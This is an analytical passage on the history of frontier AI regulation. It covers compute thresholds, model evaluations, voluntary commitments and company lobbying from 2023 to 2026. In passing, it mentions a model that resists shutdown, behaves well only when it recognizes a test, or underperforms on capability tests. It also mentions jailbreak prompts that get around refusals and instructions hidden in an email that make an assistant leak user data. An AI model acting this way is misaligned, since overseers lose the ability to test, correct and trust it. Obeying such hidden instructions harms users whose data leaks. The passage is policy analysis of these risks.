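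Press coverage supports this. Two coders read 400 sentences about danger from Ryazanov and colleagues' sample, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific threats such as fraud, although vague warnings also roughly doubled. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about short-term risks increased more after the launch than those about long-term risks.

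Warnings of extinction may not grip the public enough to displace other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilization, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners for strict rules on frontier models were using a poor message for the public, whatever its effect on ministers.

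The critics have a stronger case about how officials spent their time, which none of these studies measured. At Bletchley the governments acknowledged that bias, privacy and fairness needed attention, but they welcomed work on them in other forums and reserved their joint agenda for frontier risk. Britain then set up an institute to test advanced models. The summit lasted two days and the new institute could hire only so many people, so giving priority to frontier risk left less time and staff for other subjects. The effect did not extend to every legislature, though. Colorado passed its law on algorithmic discrimination six months after the summit.

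## 2023: the argument for regulating the model, and for compute as its measure

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by 24 researchers and lawyers from AI companies, universities, think tanks and a law firm, argued for regulating the model itself. One of the 24, Jonas Schuett, had advised lawmakers in 2019 to regulate particular techniques, applications or capabilities. The group accepted that rules for particular sectors were useful, but argued that these would probably miss some of the most severe risks. Signing the paper did not commit anyone to every claim, and two of the signatories, Sara Hooker and Gillian Hadfield, later published very different views of compute thresholds.

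### Why rules about uses might fall short

Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three problems, one of which they called the unexpected capabilities problem. A developer can predict a model's average error fairly well, but not which tasks it will be able to do. As language models grew, researchers had seen them improve suddenly at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that the scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Abilities can also appear after release, when users discover better prompts or connect a model to a search engine. A rule about uses works only if somebody knows in advance which uses are risky. If a company sells a model as a writing assistant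 and it turns out to be able to help design a pathogen, rules for hospitals and power stations will not apply.

Some researchers doubt that these jumps are real, because the way a test is scored can produce them. Suppose the share of digits a model gets right rises from 50 to 90 percent. If errors are independent, its chance of getting all of a five-digit answer right rises from 3 percent (0.5^5) to 59 percent (0.9^5), so steady progress looks like a jump. Anderljung and colleagues replied that often only the whole answer matters, and that nobody knows beforehand which gradual measure would predict the jump. That reply is fair for now, but it implies that better measurement could reduce the problem.

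The deployment safety problem is that developers struggle to control even a capability they know about. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send out the user's private data. Rules about uses deter people who fear penalties, but criminals and hostile governments often don't fear them. The developer can still strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. But this problem supports model rules less clearly than the other two problems do. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that whether an output is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that the developer cannot see. A test before release could show that a model writes persuasively, but not whether a customer will use it for advertising or propaganda.

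The proliferation problem is that models spread. Within a week of Meta's release of LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, users had posted its parameters on several websites. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had developed Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars but running one cost far less, which meant that many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. A thief could also take a model before its developer released it, when rules on its use would not yet apply. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to begin during development.

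The same examples suggest that if competitors reproduce a capability within a year or two, rules for the leading developers will delay its spread without preventing it. The delay may still be valuable because, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, it gives others time to prepare defenses. Anderljung and colleagues listed the future cost of training among their main uncertainties. They thought that if millions of people could afford to train frontier models, governments might do better to regulate uses and defend against attacks. Their case for regulating models therefore depended on there being few developers. It was also precautionary, because no model in use in July 2023 appeared to them to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet their definition.

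### Standards, visibility and compliance

The paper proposed three building blocks for regulation. First, governments would support the writing of safety standards, since few existed for the most advanced models. Second, they would need regular information about who was developing what, which they could get through mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. Third, they would need a way to make developers comply, with options ranging from voluntary certification to fines by a supervisory authority to licensing.

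Anderljung and colleagues suggested standards under which a developer would test each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts test it too, and decide how to release it based on the results. A chatbot that can answer schoolchildren's questions about biology would need no special restrictions. If an assistant could help develop vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them, the developer might check customers' identities and prohibit some applications. If a model could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture, the developer should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

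Regulators could require a license only to release a model, as they do with drugs, or to train one as well. Requiring permission during development is less common, but the United States already requires a special certificate to test experimental aircraft, and laboratories must register before they handle certain dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. They worried that it would concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that regulators who relied on industry for expertise would come to favor it. They added in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity, so the argument for examining models left open whether permission should attach to a training run or to a company.

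### Testing a model for danger

These standards depend on somebody being able to find out whether a model is dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published two months earlier, had described how to do that. The two papers share seven authors. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, and an alignment evaluation tests whether it is inclined to, for example by checking if it resists shutdown or pursues goals that nobody gave it. The earlier paper lists nine kinds of dangerous capability, including finding and exploiting software flaws, manipulating people, helping to acquire weapons, and spreading to other computers without human help. It defines extreme risks as those involving harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable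 disruption to politics and society.

Some of this testing had already begun. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had tested whether the models could spread by themselves. Google DeepMind was working on a game that measures manipulation by having a model try to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

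Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to look for warning signs in smaller models before a large training run, then test at intervals during the run and pause if the results were worrying enough. Developers would test again before release and continue afterwards. As a rule of thumb, an evaluator should assume that someone will misuse the model, or that it will act against its developer's wishes, and then judge whether its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm. An evaluator could therefore assess a model without knowing its purpose, whereas the European Commission's 2021 draft had tied testing to the purpose the provider intended.

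Evaluations can easily miss a model's capabilities and risks. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its performance, so a test at its release would have underestimated it. A model that can recognize a test might behave well only during the test. Developers might also train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues left structural risks out of their proposal because these depend so heavily on factors outside the model. A government that built its rules around evaluations would therefore mostly miss such risks.

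### A definition that works before training

A law that covers training as well as release needs a definition that developers can apply before they start training, and the pause letter had not provided one. Appendix A of *Frontier AI Regulation* starts from this requirement and acknowledges that the paper's own definition, a foundation model that could have dangerous capabilities, is too imprecise for a law. It argues that a legal definition could instead refer to the planned training process, including its data, algorithms and compute, rather than to features of the finished model such as its test scores.

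They then considered each part of the definition separately. An expert regulator could keep and revise a list of the capabilities that are dangerous enough, but might gradually extend it until it burdened harmless work. They thought a legislature could restrain the regulator by requiring it to weigh the scale and probability of harm, but expected such estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious". A law could define a foundation model by the breadth of its training data, so that a model trained on text from across the web would qualify and one trained on weather records would not. It could also list particular designs or abilities.

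That left the question of which planned models might turn out to be dangerous. "Frontier AI Regulation" identified no rigorous way to tell and made no definite recommendation. One option was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". Such a rule is simple and objective, and developers can apply it in advance because they plan their use of compute carefully. It also spares small developers. A training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone, so anyone who could pay for it could probably also pay to comply. The main drawback is that better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous over time. The paper suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

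Another option was to cover only models likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe, so that the boundary would move as evidence came in. But better data or a better algorithm can make a new model more capable than a safe predecessor that used more compute. A regulator would need sensitive technical information to judge whether a new model was more capable for these reasons.

A compute threshold also has an obvious loophole. One developer could publish a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another could train it with 2 × 10^25 more, taking the total past the 10^26 threshold. A possible remedy in the paper was to set minimal requirements for openly releasing models up to one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold.

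They found none of these options fully satisfying. Some of the group would have left danger out of the definition and covered any attempt to develop new and broad capabilities, for instance by including any model trained with more compute than those already in use. The appendix mentions 10^26 a second time, as a possible threshold below which models would be exempt. This is a more modest use of the number, because a government needs only to be confident that smaller models are harmless to exempt them, while making 10^26 a trigger implies some reason to be suspicious of larger ones.

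President Biden's executive order used the same number less than four months later. No published account appears to show that its drafters took it from Appendix A, and others were proposing similar thresholds. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, recalls a July 2023 proposal with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly for a threshold just above GPT-4. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Egan and Heim, suggested starting at about GPT-4's level. Since 10^26 was the first power of ten above the largest existing models, anyone who wanted to cover only the next generation could have arrived at it independently. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that neither the order nor the AI Act justifies its number.

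### What a state can count from outside

The political scientist James C. Scott introduced the idea of legibility in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Legibility is how easily officials can identify, count and compare the things they govern, and states often had to create it before they could tax or conscript anyone. Hadfield retells some of Scott's examples. The Qin state in China imposed surnames from the fourth century BCE, and tax authorities elsewhere drew maps that assigned each plot of land to a taxpayer, replacing overlapping local rights that only villagers understood.

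Officials tend to prefer measures they can take from outside, even rough ones. Scott's book describes a French tax on doors and windows. Large houses usually have more of both, so an assessor could estimate a house's size from the street. People responded by building houses with fewer openings, and in Scott's account the health of the rural population suffered for more than a century.

Training compute is a similar kind of measure. Heim and Koessler argue that it is currently the best one for deciding which models deserve attention. It is linked to risk indirectly, through loss and then capability. A more capable model can do more damage because people can misuse it in more ways and more people rely on it. Each link is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

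Their other reasons are practical. Compute is easy to calculate in advance, and it is a hard measure to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same algorithm gets a weaker model. Outsiders can also check it. Egan and Heim point out that cloud companies, which rent out chips by the hour, can add up a customer's operations without seeing any of its data. This check is harder to apply to a developer like Google, which trains models on its own chips.

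Compute also correlates with cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that, assuming cheap chip rental, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, so a high threshold exempts startups and universities. This protection weakens over time, because the computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million training run would cost $7 million after seven years.

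Heim and Koessler rated compute against ten other measures. The table shows their ratings for compute and four of the others. They describe the ratings, which are based on their own judgment rather than an experiment, as a first pass.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Tracks cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
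| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |

Compute rates only middling for tracking risk, below both capability tests and risk estimates. Its advantage comes from the other five columns, which mostly describe how easily officials can apply a measure. Capability tests do badly on evasion because a company can pick the tests that suit it or design a model to underperform on them. Risk estimates depend on expert judgment about a huge number of scenarios, with little history to go on. Developers can also lower a model's parameter count by removing less useful parameters, without necessarily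 making the model less capable.

The number of users works less well as a legal measure for models than for online platforms. A model has no users before its release, and if somebody steals it, the developer cannot count the thief's customers. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses this measure for platforms, imposing extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### Is the proxy good enough?

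Hooker, who led the research lab at the model developer Cohere, argued in July 2024 that the existing thresholds were likely to fail. Much of the evidence concerned small models that outperform large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion. Hooker attributed such results to better data and optimization, and noted that letting a model compute for longer when it answers can change its risk without changing its training compute.

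A model's training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters (C ≈ 6 × P × D). Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and took about 4 × 10^24, so Llama-3 8B outperformed it with roughly a fifth of the compute, as Hooker's argument requires. But BLOOM, another of Hooker's examples of a large model that did poorly, used less compute than Llama-3 8B. It had 176 billion parameters but trained on only 366 billion tokens, which took about 4 × 10^23 operations.

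All three models were also well below 10^25. They show that compute is an unreliable way to rank ordinary models, but they are weaker evidence about the best ones. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, replies to critics that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Hooker also objected that the rules seemed to neglect present harms in favor of speculative ones, since toxic output and leaks of memorized personal data occur in models far below either threshold, while no model in use had reached the American one. Researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so any particular threshold was hard to defend. The rules also did not make clear how to count operations. Finally, Hooker cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it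 becomes a target.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarizes the argument for policymakers, warns that developers may work on staying under the threshold instead of reducing risk. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, likewise describes thresholds as one more incentive to use less compute. Developers would be acting like homeowners who bricked up windows to avoid a window tax. But compute is expensive, so developers already have strong reasons to use less of it, and a reporting duty probably adds little.

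Hooker proposed an index that combines several measures, and a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year. Applied to compute, that threshold would rise as training budgets grew, so that it kept covering only the leading models. Anderljung and colleagues had also suggested automatic adjustment, but their threshold would fall as algorithms improved, so that it kept covering the same level of capability. Heim and Koessler see reasons for both, since a lower threshold catches more risky models and a higher one spares smaller developers. If the threshold stays at 10^26 operations, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

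Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism but say that Hooker misunderstands what the thresholds are for. They think compute should serve only as an initial filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly carries out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a limit. Heim and Koessler would require a developer that crosses the compute threshold to notify the government and test its model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. If the model proved harmless, the developer could drop its precautions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which Koessler wrote with Schuett and Anderljung, adds that compute should not set the conditions for allowing a risky activity. A government that followed this advice could use compute to decide which developers must apply for a license, but not to decide whether to grant it.

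A harmless model that crosses the threshold creates some unnecessary work for its developer, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) considers extra paperwork a small burden if it lets a government monitor the most advanced models. Dangerous models below the threshold are a bigger problem for the filter argument, because they never reach the more accurate second test. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to cover some of them. How serious the gap is depends on whether dangerous capabilities appear first in the models with the most training compute, and evidence since 2024 has made that less certain.

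### Registering models

Hadfield defends a threshold by arguing that governments can no longer see AI well enough, an argument that does not rely on any link between compute and risk. Before ChatGPT they could, because AI came inside the products and processes of identifiable businesses, such as a bank's software for credit decisions. General-purpose models have no fixed use, nobody understands in scientific detail how they work, and their developers keep the methods secret. Regulators can buy a car and crash-test it, and can use public science to predict how it will perform, but outside researchers can neither rebuild the largest AI models nor predict what they will do.

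In 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a national registry. Before deploying an advanced model in the country, a developer would have to tell the government, in confidence, the model's size, training compute, data sources, test history and any known capabilities and risks. The model would not have to meet any standard. The proposed threshold, just above GPT-4, marked the limit of the government's knowledge, and Hadfield stresses that it was not an estimate of where danger begins. Hooker's complaint about the choice of number is therefore less damaging, because the threshold only has to separate familiar models from unfamiliar ones.

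Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers in many countries must check that a new employee is allowed to work. Developers, including foreign ones, would therefore need to register in order to sell. If one company disclosed a dangerous capability that others had not yet tested for, the government could suspend the registrations of the models concerned and quickly stop their use. Hadfield leaves open whether a firm that downloads a freely available model for internal use should also have to check.

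Such a registry would be more powerful than a list of models. Developers could register without the government approving their models, so it would not be licensing in the usual sense. But the government could suspend any registration and penalize customers for using unregistered models, which would give it much of a licensing authority's power over models already on the market.

### A reason or a justification?

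An official can count the operations used to train a model without knowing what the model can do. Lawmakers may therefore have chosen frontier models because their compute was easy to measure, even though Hadfield describes these models as hard for governments to see. Compute thresholds use the operation count to identify models whose capabilities governments should investigate.

Judging by the timing, legibility could have influenced lawmakers. In July 2023, Appendix A listed simplicity, objectivity and advance notice as advantages of compute, and by October Egan and Heim had explained how cloud companies could check the figures. Heim and Koessler's systematic defense of compute came too late to shape the executive order or the EU AI Act, because it was published in 2024, after the order had appeared and EU lawmakers had agreed on the Act. The European Commission gave a rationale closer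 to Hadfield's, saying in a passage Cohere quotes that the capabilities of models above its threshold were "not yet well enough understood".

The order of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that legibility explains the choice of trigger better than the choice of unit. The paper chooses the model as the object of regulation because of the three problems, none of which concerns how easily a government can count operations. It introduces compute afterwards, as one unsatisfying way for a law to define the models of concern.

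It also does not single out models, since governments can count chips and require companies to report their research spending. Because compute closely tracks cost, a threshold of 10^26 operations was in practice partly a test of company wealth, and a law could have named the wealthy companies directly. Without such a number, though, people who wanted rules for frontier models would have been left with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which no developer could apply before training.

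## 2023 to 2026: what developers offered, and what they opposed

On May 16, 2023, two months before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate companies like his at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing (*Oversight of A.I*, 2023). According to *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*, he first recommended a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He then recommended safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations.

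The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman told the senators they could set the threshold by computing power, but that he preferred one based on capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities were worrying, Altman was reluctant to answer. He also wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, which GeekWire noted included OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. A licensing law of this kind would therefore have applied to OpenAI from the start.

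### Promises about the next model

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack new models to find flaws (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to guard unreleased model weights (a model's parameters) against theft. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model and help users recognize AI-generated images and audio. Finally, they agreed to reward people who find flaws, research bias and privacy, and use AI against problems such as cancer.

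The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) calls these promises "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Many of them mentioned particular models, and those applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as any that surpassed GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this scope excluded any model only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently narrower systems too. The companies could therefore keep most of these promises without changing the models they already sold.

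Eight more companies, including IBM, Salesforce and Stability AI, signed in September, and the text for that round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the point of comparison. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that models were now compared with the most advanced model the signing company itself had produced. Under the July wording, a company that never surpassed GPT-4 would have had little to do.

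The July signatories had also promised to create or join a forum for sharing safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

Governments needed access to models to test them themselves. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that Britain's AI Safety Institute had not managed to test most of the leading models before release. That August its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, and in the fall the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. The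 agreements were voluntary, and neither institute could stop a release.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China and Mistral from France, made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a framework defining the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. In a progress report nine months later, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework, which dated from December 2023, so it had met part of the Seoul commitment, at least in outline, before making it.

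### Why cooperation suited the model

These companies already organized their safety work around model releases. In a statement for the British summit, OpenAI described evaluating "each new major model released". Before GPT-4 came out, outside experts tested whether it could help people build weapons or increase cyber risks. OpenAI published a report on such tests alongside the model.

An official who asked a developer for its safety tests was likely to receive a report about a model. Developers had much less evidence about how models were used, because a company that sells access to a model often knows little about what its customers build. They had even less on the combined effects of many companies' models, which no single developer can observe.

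Governments also depended on the companies for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and turn for it to the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Another advantage of voluntary commitments was that the White House could get them without Congress passing anything.

OpenAI said that it hoped to influence legislation. When it announced the July commitments, its vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, described them as contributing "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. Three months later, President Biden's executive order required developers of models above its compute threshold to report their red-teaming results and how they protected model weights, which were the subjects of the first and third commitments.

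### What each motive would predict

Many critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms welcome costly rules because those rules keep competitors out. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a version in which moral campaigners persuade lawmakers that a problem is serious, and industry lobbyists then bend the rules toward "raising their rivals' costs". It calls the campaigners "Baptists", after the churches that supported bans on alcohol. The lobbyists correspond to the bootleggers who profited from those bans.

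If leading developers wanted model rules for this reason, we would expect them to have supported binding versions when legislators proposed them, especially versions that would burden newer rivals. If governments instead depended on the companies, we would expect governments to have adopted the tests and categories that companies already used, even if the companies were lobbying for something else. If the companies were sincerely worried about extreme risks, we would expect them to have accepted binding rules that burdened them, and to have kept their promises when doing so became inconvenient.

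### Lobbying in Brussels

The earliest case was in the EU, where lawmakers were already negotiating the AI Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission records to reconstruct OpenAI's requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A source at the Commission recalled that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

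That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have made text and image generators high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include that amendment or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It put fewer duties on providers of foundation models, a separate category that OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported. Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that deliberately applied AI to a high-risk use.

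This is hard to reconcile with Stigler's theory. These three companies could have afforded strict duties for general-purpose models more easily than a new competitor could, yet all three resisted them. Their lobbying is consistent with simply wanting lighter regulation. It also casts some doubt on the sincerity of Altman's public calls for regulation. So does his statement in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, although he then backed down. But the high-risk tier was designed for uses such as hiring and exam grading, so someone could worry about AI-designed pathogens and still think the tier a poor fit for GPT-3.

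The companies also disagreed about the unit of regulation. OpenAI came to support a category for models, while Microsoft and Google wanted the main duties to depend on how models were used.

### What policy experts saw

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how industry was influencing American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and other researchers, six people or groups from US advocacy organizations, think tanks and foundations, and four European policy experts. They invited nobody from companies developing general-purpose models. They defined capture more broadly than Stigler did, as any policy against the public interest that results from industry influence, including rules that are too weak.

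Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. The majority feared weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One said AI companies were not yet trying to do this because they had not yet commercialized their products successfully. Another said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

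A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because such a law costs it little and forces its competitors to catch up. Rules for testing models fit this description, since the leading developers were already testing theirs.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, ahead of direct advocacy (13) and influence through academia (10). Some thought the White House commitments and companies' own safety policies were setting the agenda for regulation. But three interviewees said companies had lobbied for rules on individual uses instead of on general-purpose systems. If both observations are right, companies were giving governments a ready-made way to regulate models while some of them argued against doing so, which is what dependence predicts. The evidence is thin because it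 rests on the impressions of a small group of experts, interviewed before the United States had enforced any rule for general-purpose AI.

### Company staff and outside funders

Company employees also helped make the case for regulating models. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, eight of whom listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. A ninth had contributed while working as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper was not solely the companies' work, since 15 authors had no developer affiliation. It warned of regulatory capture and, as a safeguard, recommended seeking detailed advice from academia and civil society before putting its proposals into practice.

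Philanthropists paid for some of the expertise inside government. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon's main backer was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that had long supported work on catastrophic AI risk. Critics told Politico that Horizon and its funders were steering Congress toward distant dangers and toward licensing that would favor the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit.

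A foundation that fears catastrophe and a company seeking to keep out rivals have different motives, but R Street's theory predicts that they may support the same law. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that some government roles had no funding unless an outside party provided it. The effect on policy is also uncertain. The former congressional staffer thought more technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation.

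### The companies divide over SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the clearest test of the companies' motives. It covered only models that required enormous computation and cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted nearly all startups.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government, rather than states, should regulate frontier models, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes, including removing penalties for companies whose models had not yet caused harm. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who had founded xAI about a year earlier, supported the bill,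 as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some at companies that opposed it.

Stigler's theory would predict almost the reverse, with the established companies in favor and the newcomer against. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which criticizes centralized AI regulation, observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. OpenAI may still have hoped for a federal law that suited it better, but that would again suggest a preference for lighter rules.

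Anthropic's support is some evidence of sincerity, because the bill would have made its safety plans legally binding. But Anthropic had already published a safety policy in 2023, so complying would have been easier for it than for a company without one. Its support is therefore also consistent with the staffer's theory about writing existing practice into law. The employees' letter is harder to explain by self-interest, and it shows that a company's lobbying did not necessarily represent the views of the people building its models.

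### Keeping promises without a law

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had satisfied them. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

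The 16 companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights. They averaged 17 percent across its three indicators, and 11 of them earned no points.

A score of zero does not prove a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything either, because a company may have been doing the same things already. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and came with no way to monitor them.

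*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an August 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, was harsher. It said that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, and that no external standard had stopped them. OpenAI, for example, revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow itself to relax safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety documentation.

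Such retreats do not necessarily mean that the original concern was insincere. A company that believes in its safeguards may still drop them if it expects to lose customers to a less careful rival, and OpenAI's revision refers to that situation. Such a company has a strong reason to want a law that binds everyone, but in May 2025 Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasts this with his call for a licensing agency two years before. Executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave testified at the same hearing, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that all four witnesses urged a hands-off approach.

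The timing suggests that politics mattered. Altman asked for licensing when senators of both parties were worried about AI, and for regulatory restraint after President Trump revoked Biden's order. Sincere concern about the risks does not explain the change well, since models had become more capable in the meantime.

### The blueprints of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published blueprints for federal legislation in 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the one OpenAI issued on June 2. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to submit frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Trump administration's new name for the US safety institute, for testing before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The law would also override state laws on the same risks.

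OpenAI's blueprint does not define "severe risk", on which many of its duties depend, or the threshold for being covered. Khan points out that without a threshold nobody can tell whether the blueprint would protect startups or the established companies. A startup would have to begin paying for audits and evaluations just as it reached the frontier. The blueprint would also have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it tests. Khan thinks this is avoidable, because the government could acquire the access and staff it needs to evaluate models on its own.

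Anthropic published its framework eight days later. It proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. ARI complained that none of the proposals would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That seems unfair to Anthropic's framework, since a test that can stop a deployment is such a requirement, though how well it works would depend greatly on who writes the test.

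The table compares the triggers in several of the developers' offers, including Anthropic's July 2025 proposal for a transparency law.

| Date | Offer | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman's licensing agency | Work above an unspecified level of capability |
| July 2023 | White House commitments, first round | A model more powerful than the current industry frontier |
| September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | A model more powerful than the company's own best |
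| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | A general-purpose model or system that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones |
| July 2025 | Anthropic's transparency proposal | A large developer, for example one with about $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier models and "large frontier developers", with no threshold |

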